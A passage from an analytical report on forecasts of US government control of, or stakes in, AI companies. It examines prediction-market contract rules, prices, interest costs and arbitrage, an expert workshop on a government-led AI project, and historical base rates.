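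Traders' incentives are also disputed. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) reports that traders can use mana to donate to charity and that they care about its value. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation rate by 90% after a short grace period, the number of donations to one popular fund rose more than a hundredfold in a week. Traders also compete for places on a monthly leaderboard, and one successful trader called doing well "somewhat of a badge of honour".

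Both incentives are weak on a nationalization market. At the reduced rate of 1,000 mana to the dollar, total trading was worth about $8 on Young's market by September 2025 and 22 cents on the Carlini market by April 2026. A monthly leaderboard also gives people little reason to tie up mana until 2030 when they could bet on something that resolves next week. Most Manifold users who responded to an informal survey said they belonged to or were interested in the rationalist movement, where talk of AGI and government takeovers is common. A market with nine traders may have nobody from outside that group to bet against them.

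Real money does not necessarily solve these problems. In studies that Chen and colleagues cite, play-money markets predicted sports about as well as real-money markets, though real money did better on some other events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are also often too close to 50%. Rasooly and Rozzi also repeated their experiment on 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, this time pushing prices by 4 points. Prices again recovered only partly. In the days after the bets, the average price stayed higher in the markets pushed up than in those pushed down.

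## Real-money contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket

In June 2026, traders on Kalshi put the chance that the US government would take control of an AI company before 2030 at about 40%. A similarly worded question on Metaculus, with a deadline a year earlier, had stood at 20% the previous autumn. Kalshi's traders could lose real money, which should make them careful, but they had traded only 419 contracts since the market opened. At $1 each, those could pay out no more than $419 in total.

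Kalshi and Polymarket also let people bet on whether the government will become a shareholder in OpenAI or Anthropic. Those contracts cost around 20 cents in mid-2026, and they could pay out even if the stake were far too small to give the government influence over either company.

### Operational control before 2030

The control contract resolves to Yes if the government "has taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before January 1, 2030, according to the one-sentence rule reproduced by the price tracker PredictMarketCap (2026). According to Octagon AI, another tracker, the market closes early if that happens.

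That sentence doesn't define "operational control". Officials would clearly have it if they replaced OpenAI's chief executive and decided which models it trained, but probably not if they used the Defense Production Act to get an existing model sooner. It's much harder to say whether it would count if the government forced a lab to shut down, or put an official inside it with a veto over new models. Manifold's market on OpenAI explicitly counts a forced shutdown as control, but Kalshi traders have to guess whether it qualifies.

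The word "private" is also ambiguous. It could mean any company the government doesn't own, or only companies that aren't publicly traded. Google DeepMind belongs to a publicly traded company, so it would count under the first meaning but perhaps not the second. A new government laboratory shouldn't count under either, because the government would not have taken it from anyone. But if officials took charge of one military project inside OpenAI, that might count.

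The rule also has no minimum size or duration. If federal agents seized a small AI startup in a fraud case and ran it for a month while they looked for a buyer, a trader could argue that the contract should resolve Yes, even though few people would call that nationalization.

Kalshi itself settles disputes over how its contracts resolve. Under a rule change it filed in late 2024, if missing data or another problem makes the outcome impossible to determine, the exchange decides how to divide the money fairly between the two sides. The price of a contract can therefore differ from the probability of a clear takeover. Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance of a clear takeover and a 20% chance of a disputed case, and thinks Kalshi would split the disputed money evenly. The contract is then worth 0.30 × $1 + 0.20 × $0.50, or 40 cents, to that trader.

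Octagon AI recorded quotes of $0.40 for Yes and $0.62 for No in June 2026. Buying one of each would cost $1.02 and return $1. The extra $0.02 comes from the spread, the gap between buyers' offers and sellers' asking prices. Buying No at $0.62 is equivalent to selling Yes at $0.38, so the quotes implied a probability of 38% to 40%.

A 2-cent spread is fairly narrow for such a small market, but it may have been wider earlier. The price was 37% on March 18, 2026. On April 16 it fell from 43% to 34%, and two days later it returned to 43%. Those last two moves could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if one person sold to the best available buyer at 34 cents and another bought from the best available seller at 43. That is at least as likely as opinion about nationalization reversing twice in one week. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, a study of Polymarket, makes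 the general point that the more it costs to trade on information, the less of that information reaches the price.

### Bets on a government stake

Kalshi has a contract on whether the government will obtain at least 1% of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with separate prices for three deadlines. It also has a contract on stakes obtained before January 1, 2027, with a separate Yes-or-No question for each company. Polymarket's version is also split into Yes-or-No questions by company.

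| Event | Exchange | Price | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi | 40% | June 2026 |
| Stake in OpenAI before 2027 | Kalshi | 20% | March 2026 |
| Stake of at least 1% in both OpenAI and Anthropic | Kalshi | 21% | July 13, 2026 |
| Stake in OpenAI | Polymarket | 16% | July 14, 2026 |
| Stake in Anthropic | Polymarket | 20% | July 14, 2026 |

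The March price comes from Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?*, a page that displays Kalshi's prices, and the Polymarket prices come from a similar display on Accrue. Polymarket traders had exchanged only about $1,000 on each of the two AI companies. Accrue also showed that the Anthropic price had recently fallen 24.5 cents, to 20 cents.

The July prices look inconsistent. The government can't hold stakes in both companies without holding one in OpenAI, so with the same deadline and rules, the "both" contract should cost no more than the 16 cents for OpenAI alone, but it cost 21 cents. If the two deals were independent, it should cost about 3 cents, since 0.16 × 0.20 is 0.032. They probably aren't independent, because a president who wanted shares in one leading AI company would have similar reasons to want shares in the other. Unless the 21-cent contract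 had a later deadline or Kalshi's rules were looser, at least one of the prices was wrong.

Traders thought the government was more likely to invest in some other companies than in AI companies. On the same day, Polymarket's traders put the chance of a government stake at 91.5% for the quantum computing company D-Wave and 63.5% for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Around October 2026, the broker Robinhood's market *Which companies will the US take a stake in this year* showed five companies, which did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Prices ranged from 15 cents for Performance Drone Works to 29 cents for the drone company Unusual Machines.

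### What counts as a stake on Kalshi

Kalshi's general terms for these contracts, *COMPANYSTAKE*, define a stake in detail, but the control contract's one sentence doesn't define control. Suppose the Commerce Department announced in December 2026 that it was taking 2% of OpenAI in a deal due to close the following March. Whether a contract with a January 1, 2027 deadline would pay depends on what the government is getting, how much of it, when, and who reports it.

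Ordinary shares and voting shares count as a stake. Shares that OpenAI gave to the government would also count, because the terms cover any stake it "acquires or otherwise obtains". Shares held through a government investment fund count if official statements tie the fund to the government. Bonds, loans and swaps don't count, so the government could lend OpenAI billions of dollars without settling the contract.

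Warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) and convertible debt (loans that can turn into shares) count only if public reports treat the deal as equivalent to holding equity. If the Commerce Department received warrants for 2% of OpenAI, the result might depend on whether officials and journalists described the government as a shareholder or as having an option to become one.

Kalshi normally measures a stake as a percentage of all the company's outstanding equity. It adds together different classes of shares and includes any the government already held, so two holdings of 0.6% would pass a 1% threshold. The government has to reach the threshold only once, so the contract would still pay if the government sold the shares a week later. A stake just below the threshold doesn't count, and Kalshi gives the example of a 9.9% stake failing a 10% test.

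The company-by-company contract appears to have no minimum stake. It depends on whether "any part" of the federal government has taken a stake, so 0.1% of OpenAI should be enough. The contract on both companies is harder to satisfy because the government needs at least 1% of each.

The December announcement would probably satisfy Kalshi's payout rule even though the deal would close after the deadline, because the rule covers a government that has taken a stake or "announced it is taking" one. The market can expire early after such an announcement, so traders might be paid months before the government received any shares. The announcement would still count if the deal later collapsed. A statement by an official that the government was only considering an investment would not count.

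The more natural reading is that an announcement alone is enough for a Yes, since Kalshi's terms list public announcements as sufficient. This reading is also practical, because outsiders can check a government announcement more easily than the ownership of a private company. There is still some room for dispute, because one of Kalshi's examples of a Yes describes a fund that both announces and completes its purchase.

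Kalshi relies first on official statements and filings by the government or the company, including posts on official social media accounts, and then on 18 news organizations, beginning with The New York Times, the Associated Press and Bloomberg. Rumors don't count unless one of these sources has validated them. The terms are less clear about a New York Times story that relies on unnamed officials, since the newspaper is one of the sources.

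The list of sources matters because no agency publishes an official record of the government's shareholdings and nobody agrees on the total, according to *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). Securities filings might not reveal a small holding either, because the main US disclosure forms for large shareholders apply only above 5% of a public company's voting shares, well over Kalshi's 1% threshold.

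### Ownership without control

A government that owned 1% of OpenAI and 1% of Anthropic would control neither company, and it might have no votes at all if it held warrants. The 21-cent price on both companies is therefore an estimate of the chance that the US government will become an investor, not the chance that it will nationalize them.

The government could also gain control of a lab without owning any of it. Congress might pass a law that lets officials run a lab in an emergency while shareholders keep their shares. That would settle Kalshi's control contract as Yes but would not affect the stake contracts.

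A golden share could give the government real power while being far less than 1% of the company's equity. It should be enough for a Yes in the company-by-company contract, which has no minimum stake, but too small to meet the minimum in the contract on both companies. It is unclear whether its veto would amount to operational control.

A trader could therefore reasonably price a government stake at 60% and government control at 5%, or the other way round. The contracts constrain each other only in the extreme case of full government ownership of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which would almost certainly settle both contracts as Yes. If the prices are accurate, the odds of that outcome can't be higher than either contract's price for the same deadline.

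### The cost of waiting until 2030

Someone who bought the control contract in June 2026 might have had to wait about three and a half years for a payout. If the money would have earned 4% a year elsewhere, the buyer gives up that return while waiting, which changes who has a reason to trade.

If a trader earns no interest on the exchange, buying Yes at 40 cents makes sense only if they put the chance of government control above 46%, because 40 cents invested elsewhere at 4% would grow to about 46 cents by January 2030. The 62 cents needed to buy No would grow to about 71 cents, so a No buyer needs to be more than 71% sure that the government won't take control, or less than 29% sure that it will.

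Anyone who puts the chance between 29% and 46% has no reason to trade, even if they are confident it is only 30%.

If the exchange pays the same 4%, traders lose nothing by waiting, and the range shrinks to the spread, between 38% and 40%. Kalshi pays interest on open positions as well as cash, at a variable rate that was 3.50% a year on December 4, 2026. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced it and had dropped to 3.25% by July 2026.

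| Interest on the position | Beliefs that give no reason to trade |
|---|---|
| None | 29% to 46% |
| 3.5% a year | 37% to 41% |
| 4% a year | 38% to 40% |

These figures exclude trading fees, which would widen each range a little. They also depend on the rate staying the same until 2030, but Kalshi can change it at any time.

For most people who qualify for interest, then, locked-up money shouldn't distort the 40% price much. But Kalshi pays interest only to users in the United States and its territories who keep an average balance of at least $250, including the value of their positions. Buying all 419 contracts on the Yes side at 40 cents would cost $168, so someone who did that and had no other money on Kalshi would earn no interest. The 29% to 46% range applies to them.

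Without interest, the wait discourages No buyers more than Yes buyers. A No buyer ties up 62 cents and a Yes buyer only 40. A Yes buyer is also paid as soon as the government takes control, while a No buyer always has to wait until 2030. If a takeover were equally likely at any time before the deadline, a Yes buyer would need to believe its probability was above about 43%, rather than the 46% from the simpler calculation. A No buyer would still need to believe it was below 29%. Because people who think the price is too high have more reason not to trade, the price of a long-running contract like this one is more likely to be too high.

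Polymarket pays interest on far fewer markets. It calls the interest a "holding reward" and pays 4% a year. In March 2026 it listed 13 eligible events, including the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, but not the market on government stakes. This would hardly matter for a contract with less than six months left, since 84 cents spent on No in mid-July would have earned less than 2 cents by the end of December. But if a contract ran to 2030 without paying interest, a trader's estimate could differ widely from the market price and still give the trader no reason to bet.

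### When real money corrects a price

The usual defense of real-money markets is that well-informed traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, while poorly informed traders lose money and eventually stop. This is a good argument for heavily traded contracts with clear rules and near deadlines.

Arbitrage, or profiting from inconsistent prices without predicting anything, can work even faster. On Polymarket, anyone can exchange one Yes and one No for a dollar at any time. If Yes costs 15 cents and No costs 83, a trader can buy both for 98 cents, exchange them, and make 2 cents immediately, with no interest lost to waiting. But this only makes the two prices add up to about a dollar. Prices of 16 and 84 cents do, and so do 40 and 60, so this kind of arbitrage can't show whether the government's chance of buying into OpenAI is 16% or 40%.

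The inconsistent July prices should have allowed arbitrage. Ignoring the spread, a trader could have bought No on "both companies" at Kalshi for 79 cents and Yes on OpenAI at Polymarket for 16 cents, a total of 95 cents, and made at least 5 cents whatever happened. If the government took no stake in OpenAI, the Kalshi contract would pay $1. If it took one, the Polymarket contract would pay $1, and the Kalshi contract would pay another $1 if Anthropic was left out.

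This trade works only if the deadlines match and both exchanges define a stake in the same way. Suppose the government announced deals with both companies in December and Polymarket required completed purchases. Kalshi would settle its contract as Yes and Polymarket as No, and the trader would lose the whole 95 cents. A cautious trader would want more than a 5-cent profit to take that risk, so prices on the two exchanges can stay a few cents apart.

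Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a July 2026 post by the founder of a company that builds tools for traders, gives an example in which the delay before payout is enough to stop traders from correcting a price. The Seattle Seahawks were priced at 10.5% to win the next Super Bowl on Polymarket and 8.5% on Kalshi. If Kalshi was right, buying No on Polymarket would earn a little over 2% in expectation. But the money would be tied up for nine months without interest, while US Treasury debt would pay more than 3% over the same period.

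The post also compares the money needed to move two Polymarket prices. About $600,000 would shift JD Vance's odds in the 2028 election by a tenth of a percentage point, while $30,000 would buy every No contract on offer in the Seahawks market. Quantcha attributes the difference to interest, which Polymarket pays on the election but not on football. This explanation is surely too simple, since a presidential election would attract more money anyway. Kalshi's control contract is also good evidence that interest is not the full explanation, because Kalshi pays interest on it and almost nobody trades it.

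The more basic problem with the control contract is that traders can win very little. Suppose an expert has good reason to think the true chance is 20%. A No contract that sells for 62 cents is then worth 80 cents, an expected gain of 18 cents. If the expert could buy as many contracts as all traders had exchanged by June 2026, the expected profit would be about $75, and it would take until 2030 to collect. That is too little to justify weeks of research into emergency powers. Large bets would be possible in principle, and Kalshi's terms for stake contracts set a position accountability level, the size at which an exchange may start to question a trader's holdings, at $25,000. But a large order needs traders to take the other side, and in such a small market it would push the price up before most of it was filled.

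Kalshi also bars anyone with material non-public information from trading these contracts, which excludes the people who would know the most, such as officials negotiating a deal with OpenAI. If the government secretly planned to take over a lab and everyone involved obeyed the rules, the price might not move until the plan leaked.

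## An expert workshop and historical base rates

Prices on Manifold and Kalshi come without reasons, and nobody can tell whether the traders know how the US government works. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, brought together eleven forecasters and policy experts to debate whether a government project would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. On average they gave this a 34% chance, assuming such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. Nationalization accounted for only 4 of those 34 percentage points.

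*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) reports the results of the expert workshop. It also estimates that the government led between 23% and 78% of comparable past projects, depending on which projects are counted as comparable.

### How the workshop ran

The organizers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, and 11 attended. Six were professional forecasters. The other five knew US AI policy, and between them they had worked for the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence research agency IARPA, and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. The organizers wanted both groups because top forecasters tend to beat subject experts on questions that resolve within a year, but were unlikely to know everything relevant about Washington.

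The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers, and revise their own. Unlike traditional Delphi groups, IDEA groups don't have to work toward a consensus, which suits a question where a consensus would probably give a false sense of certainty.

The session lasted three hours and took place online. It opened with some training in how to give probabilities, mainly for the policy experts, and a discussion of unclear points in the questions. After that:

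1. Each participant entered forecasts and reasons in an app, without seeing anyone else's.
2. The app showed everyone's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could change their own.
3. The organizers presented the historical cases, and participants could change their forecasts again.
4. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion of the disagreements.
5. Participants entered final forecasts, and the organizers averaged them.

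Participants gave a central estimate and a 90% interval. This is an odd request, since a probability already expresses uncertainty. The organizers told them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's estimate. A wide interval therefore means the participant thinks better information could change the forecast a lot.

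### What the group was predicting

The organizers called their hypothetical system AIR-10. It would help the leading teams working on algorithms and new model designs make progress ten times as fast. Faster chip design or better engineering of large training runs would not count toward this speedup.

In principle, an experiment could settle whether a system qualifies. Some research teams, chosen at random, would work for ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022, while others would work for one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which team was which would compare the results. More likely, nobody would run the experiment, and a panel of experts would have to judge by comparing the pace of research before and after the system arrived.

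This threshold is close to the one Aschenbrenner had in mind when he predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He described a system that could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into less than a year.

A project counted as government-led only if it passed two tests:

- The government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
- The government acquires the finished model, so that it can decide how to use it.

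Neither test requires officials to run the project day to day. A company's engineers could do all the work and the company could keep a copy of the model, as long as the government had formal authority to start and stop the training and got its own copy to use as it liked.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two examples of projects that count as private despite government involvement. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and has the power to stop it but never does, and the company releases the model itself. The project is private because the government hasn't acquired anything. In the other, a law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with important military uses, but the government has no say over the model's development.

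A contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic could therefore pass both tests even if no shares were sold, but buying Anthropic outright a week after the company reached AIR-10 would fail.

### How the 34% breaks down

The organizers also asked about five forms that a government-led project could take.

| Form | What happens | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% |
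| Private contractor | One company agrees to build AIR-10 for the government | 9% |
| Government lab | One government lab does the whole project | 4% |
| Nationalization | The project starts at one private lab and finishes at one government lab | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build AIR-10 | 3% |
| Any government-led project | | 34% |

These forecasts are much more consistent than the prices on most of the prediction markets. The five forms don't overlap, so their probabilities should add up to the total. They did so exactly for seven of the eleven participants, while three others were off by one point and one was off by eight.

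The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Both are well above the roughly 11% chance Metaculus forecasters gave of a government project building the first AGI. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, so the participants thought a well-informed person might consider a government project either unlikely or more likely than not.

The consortium came first largely because four participants thought the government wouldn't want to pick a winner among several strong companies. A consortium can use talent from all of them, and one participant thought it might need only coordination, not a large appropriation from Congress. The category was also broad, which raised its odds, because it covered any project with two or more labs, whoever owned them. Participants who gave it lower odds cited the rivalry between the companies and the possibility that the administration wouldn't want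 a large public-private collaboration.

A single contractor would be simpler to organize. Companies are already trying to build AIR-10, so a government contract would pay them for work they already want to do. It might also give them some legal protection, and a company could sign because it feared more coercive measures later. But the government would have to choose one company, and Congress would have to fund the contract.

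Few participants believed that a government lab could build AGI alone. Four noted that government labs are far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. One route they suggested was for the government to ban AGI research at private companies and hire the people who lost their jobs.

Workshop participants gave a government-led project about a one-in-three chance, and the form they considered most likely, a consortium of labs, is the one that most resembles the Manhattan Project. These results don't support the economist Sebastien Laye's claim, in the Washington Examiner op-ed *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), that the workshop confirmed a second Manhattan Project was "not feasible and not even in the cards". They better support his claim that participants doubted the government would push private companies aside.

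### Why nationalization got only 4%

The 4% figure is the chance of a transfer in the middle of the project that produces AIR-10, which is much more specific than the chance that the government will nationalize an AI company. The organizers defined that project as running from the start of the training run until the system reaches AIR-10 level, which might take only months.

If the government took over OpenAI in 2028, started a new training run there in 2029, and reached AIR-10 in 2030, the workshop would count the project as a government lab because all of it took place after the takeover, though most people would call it nationalization. If the government merged OpenAI with Anthropic, the result would be a consortium. If it seized OpenAI after AIR-10 was finished, or seized it but Google reached AIR-10 first, the workshop would count the first AIR-10 as private.

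The definition is also looser than the usual meaning in one respect. Transferring the unfinished model's weights to a government lab would be enough, even if the company kept its staff, shareholders and other products.

The group gave 4% to nationalization, 4% to a government lab and 14% to a consortium, so it could have assigned at most 22% to a takeover that leads to the first AIR-10. The true figure must be much lower, since a consortium can easily consist of private companies. But the forecasts don't usefully limit the probability of a later takeover, so someone could accept them all and still think the government will probably own an AI lab by 2035. Three participants said the government was more likely to acquire a system once it existed and officials had seen its strategic importance, and two said the same about nationalization.

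Participants also had reasons to doubt nationalization that didn't depend on how it was defined. Three said the political climate was against it and that the public and corporate lobbyists would probably object. Others worried that it would stifle innovation or that employees would resign in protest, and one noted that none of the historical cases had involved nationalization. However, one participant suggested that a sudden disaster might push the government to act fast.

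The argument about the political climate is somewhat weaker now. By mid-2026, according to an essay in The Cairo Review, a draft Senate bill mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The essay describes this as contingency planning, however, and still calls a takeover unlikely.

The 3% for legal compulsion is similarly narrow. It covers only cases where the government forces a company to accept the job of building AIR-10, for example under Title I of the Defense Production Act. If a company signed a contract willingly and the government then used the act to move its order to the front of the queue, the workshop would count the company as an ordinary contractor. So the odds that the government will use the act against an AI company for any purpose could be many times higher than 3%. Five participants said that compulsion would become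 more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, but two pointed out that companies are already racing to build it and don't need to be forced.

### The main disagreements

The best argument for a government-led project was national security. Three participants thought a project would become more likely if China nearly matched or overtook American AI, and one noted that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in its 2024 report to Congress. Another pointed to the government's long record of involvement in risky new technology, though a participant observed that there had been fewer such projects since the Cold War.

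However, four participants expected the government to support private companies and let them keep the lead, because American officials tend to favor markets and have little AI expertise. Another common objection, also from four participants, was that AIR-10 could arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could plan and fund a project and train a model.

Timing is probably the most important objection, because it applies even if officials want a project. They may also notice too late, since a system that speeds up research inside a company is less alarming to outsiders than one that can design a biological weapon. One participant expected labs to pass the AIR-10 threshold "without any government attention". If so, the government may start its project only after AIR-10 exists, and perhaps go on to build the first superintelligence. The workshop's 34% also excludes this possibility.

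Money could make government control more or less likely. Congress might refuse to pay for the amount of computing that frontier AI now requires, and one participant doubted that the government would want to spend enough to compete. But after a major security shock, the government might spend more than the whole industry.

### Who would be in charge

Participants gave a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would mainly control a government-led project, if there is one. The experts said 53% and the forecasters 40%. Multiplying the 46% by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance that a military or intelligence project builds the first AIR-10, which leaves about 18% for a civilian one.

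Four participants reasoned that the government would want the project for national security and so would put it in a national security agency. Three mentioned the Defense Department's large budget and bipartisan support. The main alternative is the Energy Department, which has more supercomputers and long experience running national laboratories with private partners. One participant warned that a military project might have to exclude foreign nationals, who make up much of the staff at the leading labs.

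In the historical cases, the military or intelligence agencies controlled about 77% of government-led projects, taking a simple average across the classes. The organizers calculated this figure only after the workshop, so the participants never saw it. Given how most of them responded to the other historical data, it would probably have raised their estimates.

### Five sets of historical cases

A base rate is only as good as its reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to be informative. AIR-10 resembles many past technologies in some way, so Anderson-Samways and Delaney used five classes containing 35 American innovations in total. For each innovation, they asked whether the project behind it would have passed their two tests.

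| Reference class | Government-led | Reason to compare it with AIR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | AIR-10 may be extremely expensive |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is difficult, and the payoff is uncertain |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | Governments and companies both want it |
| General-purpose technologies, such as the computer | 40% | It could be useful, and profitable, in most industries |
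| Historically significant AI models | 23% | It comes from the same field |

The choice of class affects the estimate more than anything else. Someone who thinks of AIR-10 as a commercial technology might average the last two classes and get about 32%, while someone who thinks of it as a hugely expensive weapon might average the megaprojects and the dual-use technologies and get about 68%. Both approaches are defensible, and the historical record can't show which is right about AI.

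Both extreme classes have problems. The usual explanation for the 78% is that only a government can afford a megaproject, but at the 2020 output that Levin and Maas used, 0.1% of GDP was about $20 billion, which the largest AI companies can now afford. The class of AI models includes only those whose papers have more than a thousand citations, so a secret government system could never appear in it. Most of these models also come from a time when AI had little strategic importance and governments had less reason to take charge of it.

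The organizers gave participants an online tool for weighting the classes. With equal weights, it estimated a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The tool uses a regression to estimate how much each feature, such as high cost or dual use, raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then combines these effects to make a prediction for AIR-10. Its result therefore differs from the average of the five percentages, which is about 52%. The interval is so wide that it rules out very little, and it doesn't include the main uncertainty, which is whether the past is a good guide to AI at all.

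### An older count and the airplane problem

An earlier set of base rates was much lower. It covers 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023, most of them labeled in previous research by one of the workshop's two organizers. An innovation counts as controlled by the US government if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment. Projects with several kinds of leadership count as fractions.

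| Innovations | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars or the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing over $1 billion | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Costing less | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

An innovation counts as a billion-dollar project if its cost, as a share of GDP at the time, would be more than $1 billion today. The count's author thought that AGI would probably be expensive too, and so gave the costly cases three times the weight of the others, which raised the overall figure only from 28% to 31%. A scenario with ten years of cold war between the United States and China gave 30%, compared with 20% for a peaceful one.

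This count gives 28%, while three of the workshop's classes, built from much the same kinds of technology, give 40%, 57% and 63%. Geography probably explains a good part of the difference. The older list includes nanotechnology and the Standard Model of particle physics, which the workshop's organizers left out because they were not purely American achievements. A European innovation lowers the American government's share even if no American company was involved. Since the workshop asked about a system that first appears in the United States, its narrower list fits the question better.

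A reader also objected sharply to the older count, calling its data "sketchy". The count lists the US government as having had no control over the airplane, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. It also lists no government control over the decoding of the human genome, although the government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. The reader also found the list arbitrary because it includes both the whole of nanotechnology and a single type of virus experiment.

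The author replied that the labels were imperfect but reasonable on average. The relevant inventors of the airplane, for example, were the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. The reader answered that by this logic AI could never count as government-controlled, because scientists invented neural networks decades ago without government control. The author responded that nobody knows yet whether the crucial step toward AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing technologies, so it makes sense to use cases from different stages. Ideally, someone would score government control at each stage of each technology and weight the stages by their importance for AGI.

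These two labels make a surprisingly large difference. If each counts as a full case and the reader is right about both, the government's share rises from 28% to 35%. Both achievements also date from peacetime, the first flight from 1903 and the completed genome from 2003, so the peacetime share rises from 19% to 36% and the gap between war and peace disappears. The airplane would then arguably belong in the wartime group, since the reader's case for government control depends on the war. Moving it gives 39% for war and 30% for peace, a gap that is less than half the original in relative terms. The comparison between war and peace is therefore weak evidence, and the one between costly and cheap projects depends on even fewer cases. If one more of the costly projects had been under government control, their share would have been 50% instead of 38%.

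Both sides are right about the airplane, but they are answering different questions. The Wright brothers are the correct comparison for the workshop's question, which was who would build the first AIR-10. The 1940s, when private companies built aircraft to the government's orders, are more relevant to whether the government will eventually direct the AI industry. The genome is harder to defend as a case of no government control. The workshop's organizers avoided the issue by excluding the Human Genome Project on the grounds that it was an international effort.

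### Why the data changed so little

Eight of the eleven participants wrote that the historical cases led them to raise their overall forecast. Those who named a class of cases mostly mentioned megaprojects or dual-use technologies, and the government had led more than half of the projects in each. Yet Anderson-Samways and Delaney concluded that the workshop hadn't changed minds much, partly because the first forecasts predicted the final ones with an R² of 0.9.

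These findings are compatible. R² measures how closely the final forecasts fit a straight-line relationship with the initial ones, so a shift that everyone shares doesn't affect it. If three people start at 10%, 30% and 50% and each adds ten points, the R² is 1, although all three have changed their minds. A value of 0.9 shows that participants who started high or low relative to the group generally finished that way. Their fairly small average update is better evidence that they moved little.

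Some participants may also have moved back toward their original forecasts. Those forecasts predicted the final ones slightly better than the forecasts made after seeing the data did. The natural explanation is that the discussion undid part of the earlier change, though with eleven participants, just one or two could produce this pattern.

A small update was a reasonable response to the data. The participants had surely already heard of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and they knew things about today's AI industry that no list of past inventions contains. Someone who started at 25% and gave the tool's 59% a quarter of the weight would finish at about 34%. They may also have anchored on their first answers, as people often do. Their uncertainty didn't shrink. The average 90% interval was 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end, and the two participants with the lowest final forecasts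 both widened theirs considerably.

### Later expert surveys

Experts have since put odds on related events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records). In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers from May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

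That is higher than the workshop's 34% despite the earlier deadline, but the event is much milder. A government can block a release without directing the training or acquiring the model, so a block could fail both of the workshop's tests. The wording is also strict enough that the US government's suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026 didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them.

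The panel's views on timing bear on the workshop's most important objection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert who assumed that AGI would arrive this century gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, AI that outperforms most professionals in every desk job at a reasonable cost, and AIR-10 could arrive long before that. But if progress is nearly this slow, the government has more time to organize a project than four of the workshop's participants expected.

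The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign policy experts about the effects of nationalization, not its likelihood. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how their expectations would change if "a leading AI lab is nationalized or brought under direct state control" within three years. More than 60% answered that it would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which is based on 362 responses between April and June 2026. This is not evidence that those experts expect nationalization. If anything, they lean the other way, since 75% expect companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, according to Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

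National security officials would probably have to want a government AGI project before one could start. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners and found little enthusiasm for the kind of system such a project would build. They would not prioritize general-purpose, highly autonomous AI, and they preferred caution to speed. They also agreed that the government lacks its own capacity to test and evaluate AI systems, which suggests it would have to rely heavily on the companies if it launched a project. A Chinese breakthrough could change the practitioners' priorities quickly, as several of the workshop's participants expected.

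## Odds before and after DeepSeek's release in January 2025

On November 19, 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model about as good as the best American ones. Most of the odds of a government takeover or a state AGI project barely moved, and in some of the busier markets they fell, although either event might have been expected to raise them.

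### Why the odds might have risen

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, is well respected in Washington, according to Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. Its first recommendation in 2024 was for Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Several Manifold markets were about almost exactly the event the commission proposed.

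But Congress doesn't have to follow the commission's advice, and the case for this recommendation was weak. A commissioner told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Sentinel (2024), a forecasting group that publishes a weekly brief on global risks, cited a journalist who found no evidence for this claim in the commission's 793-page report.

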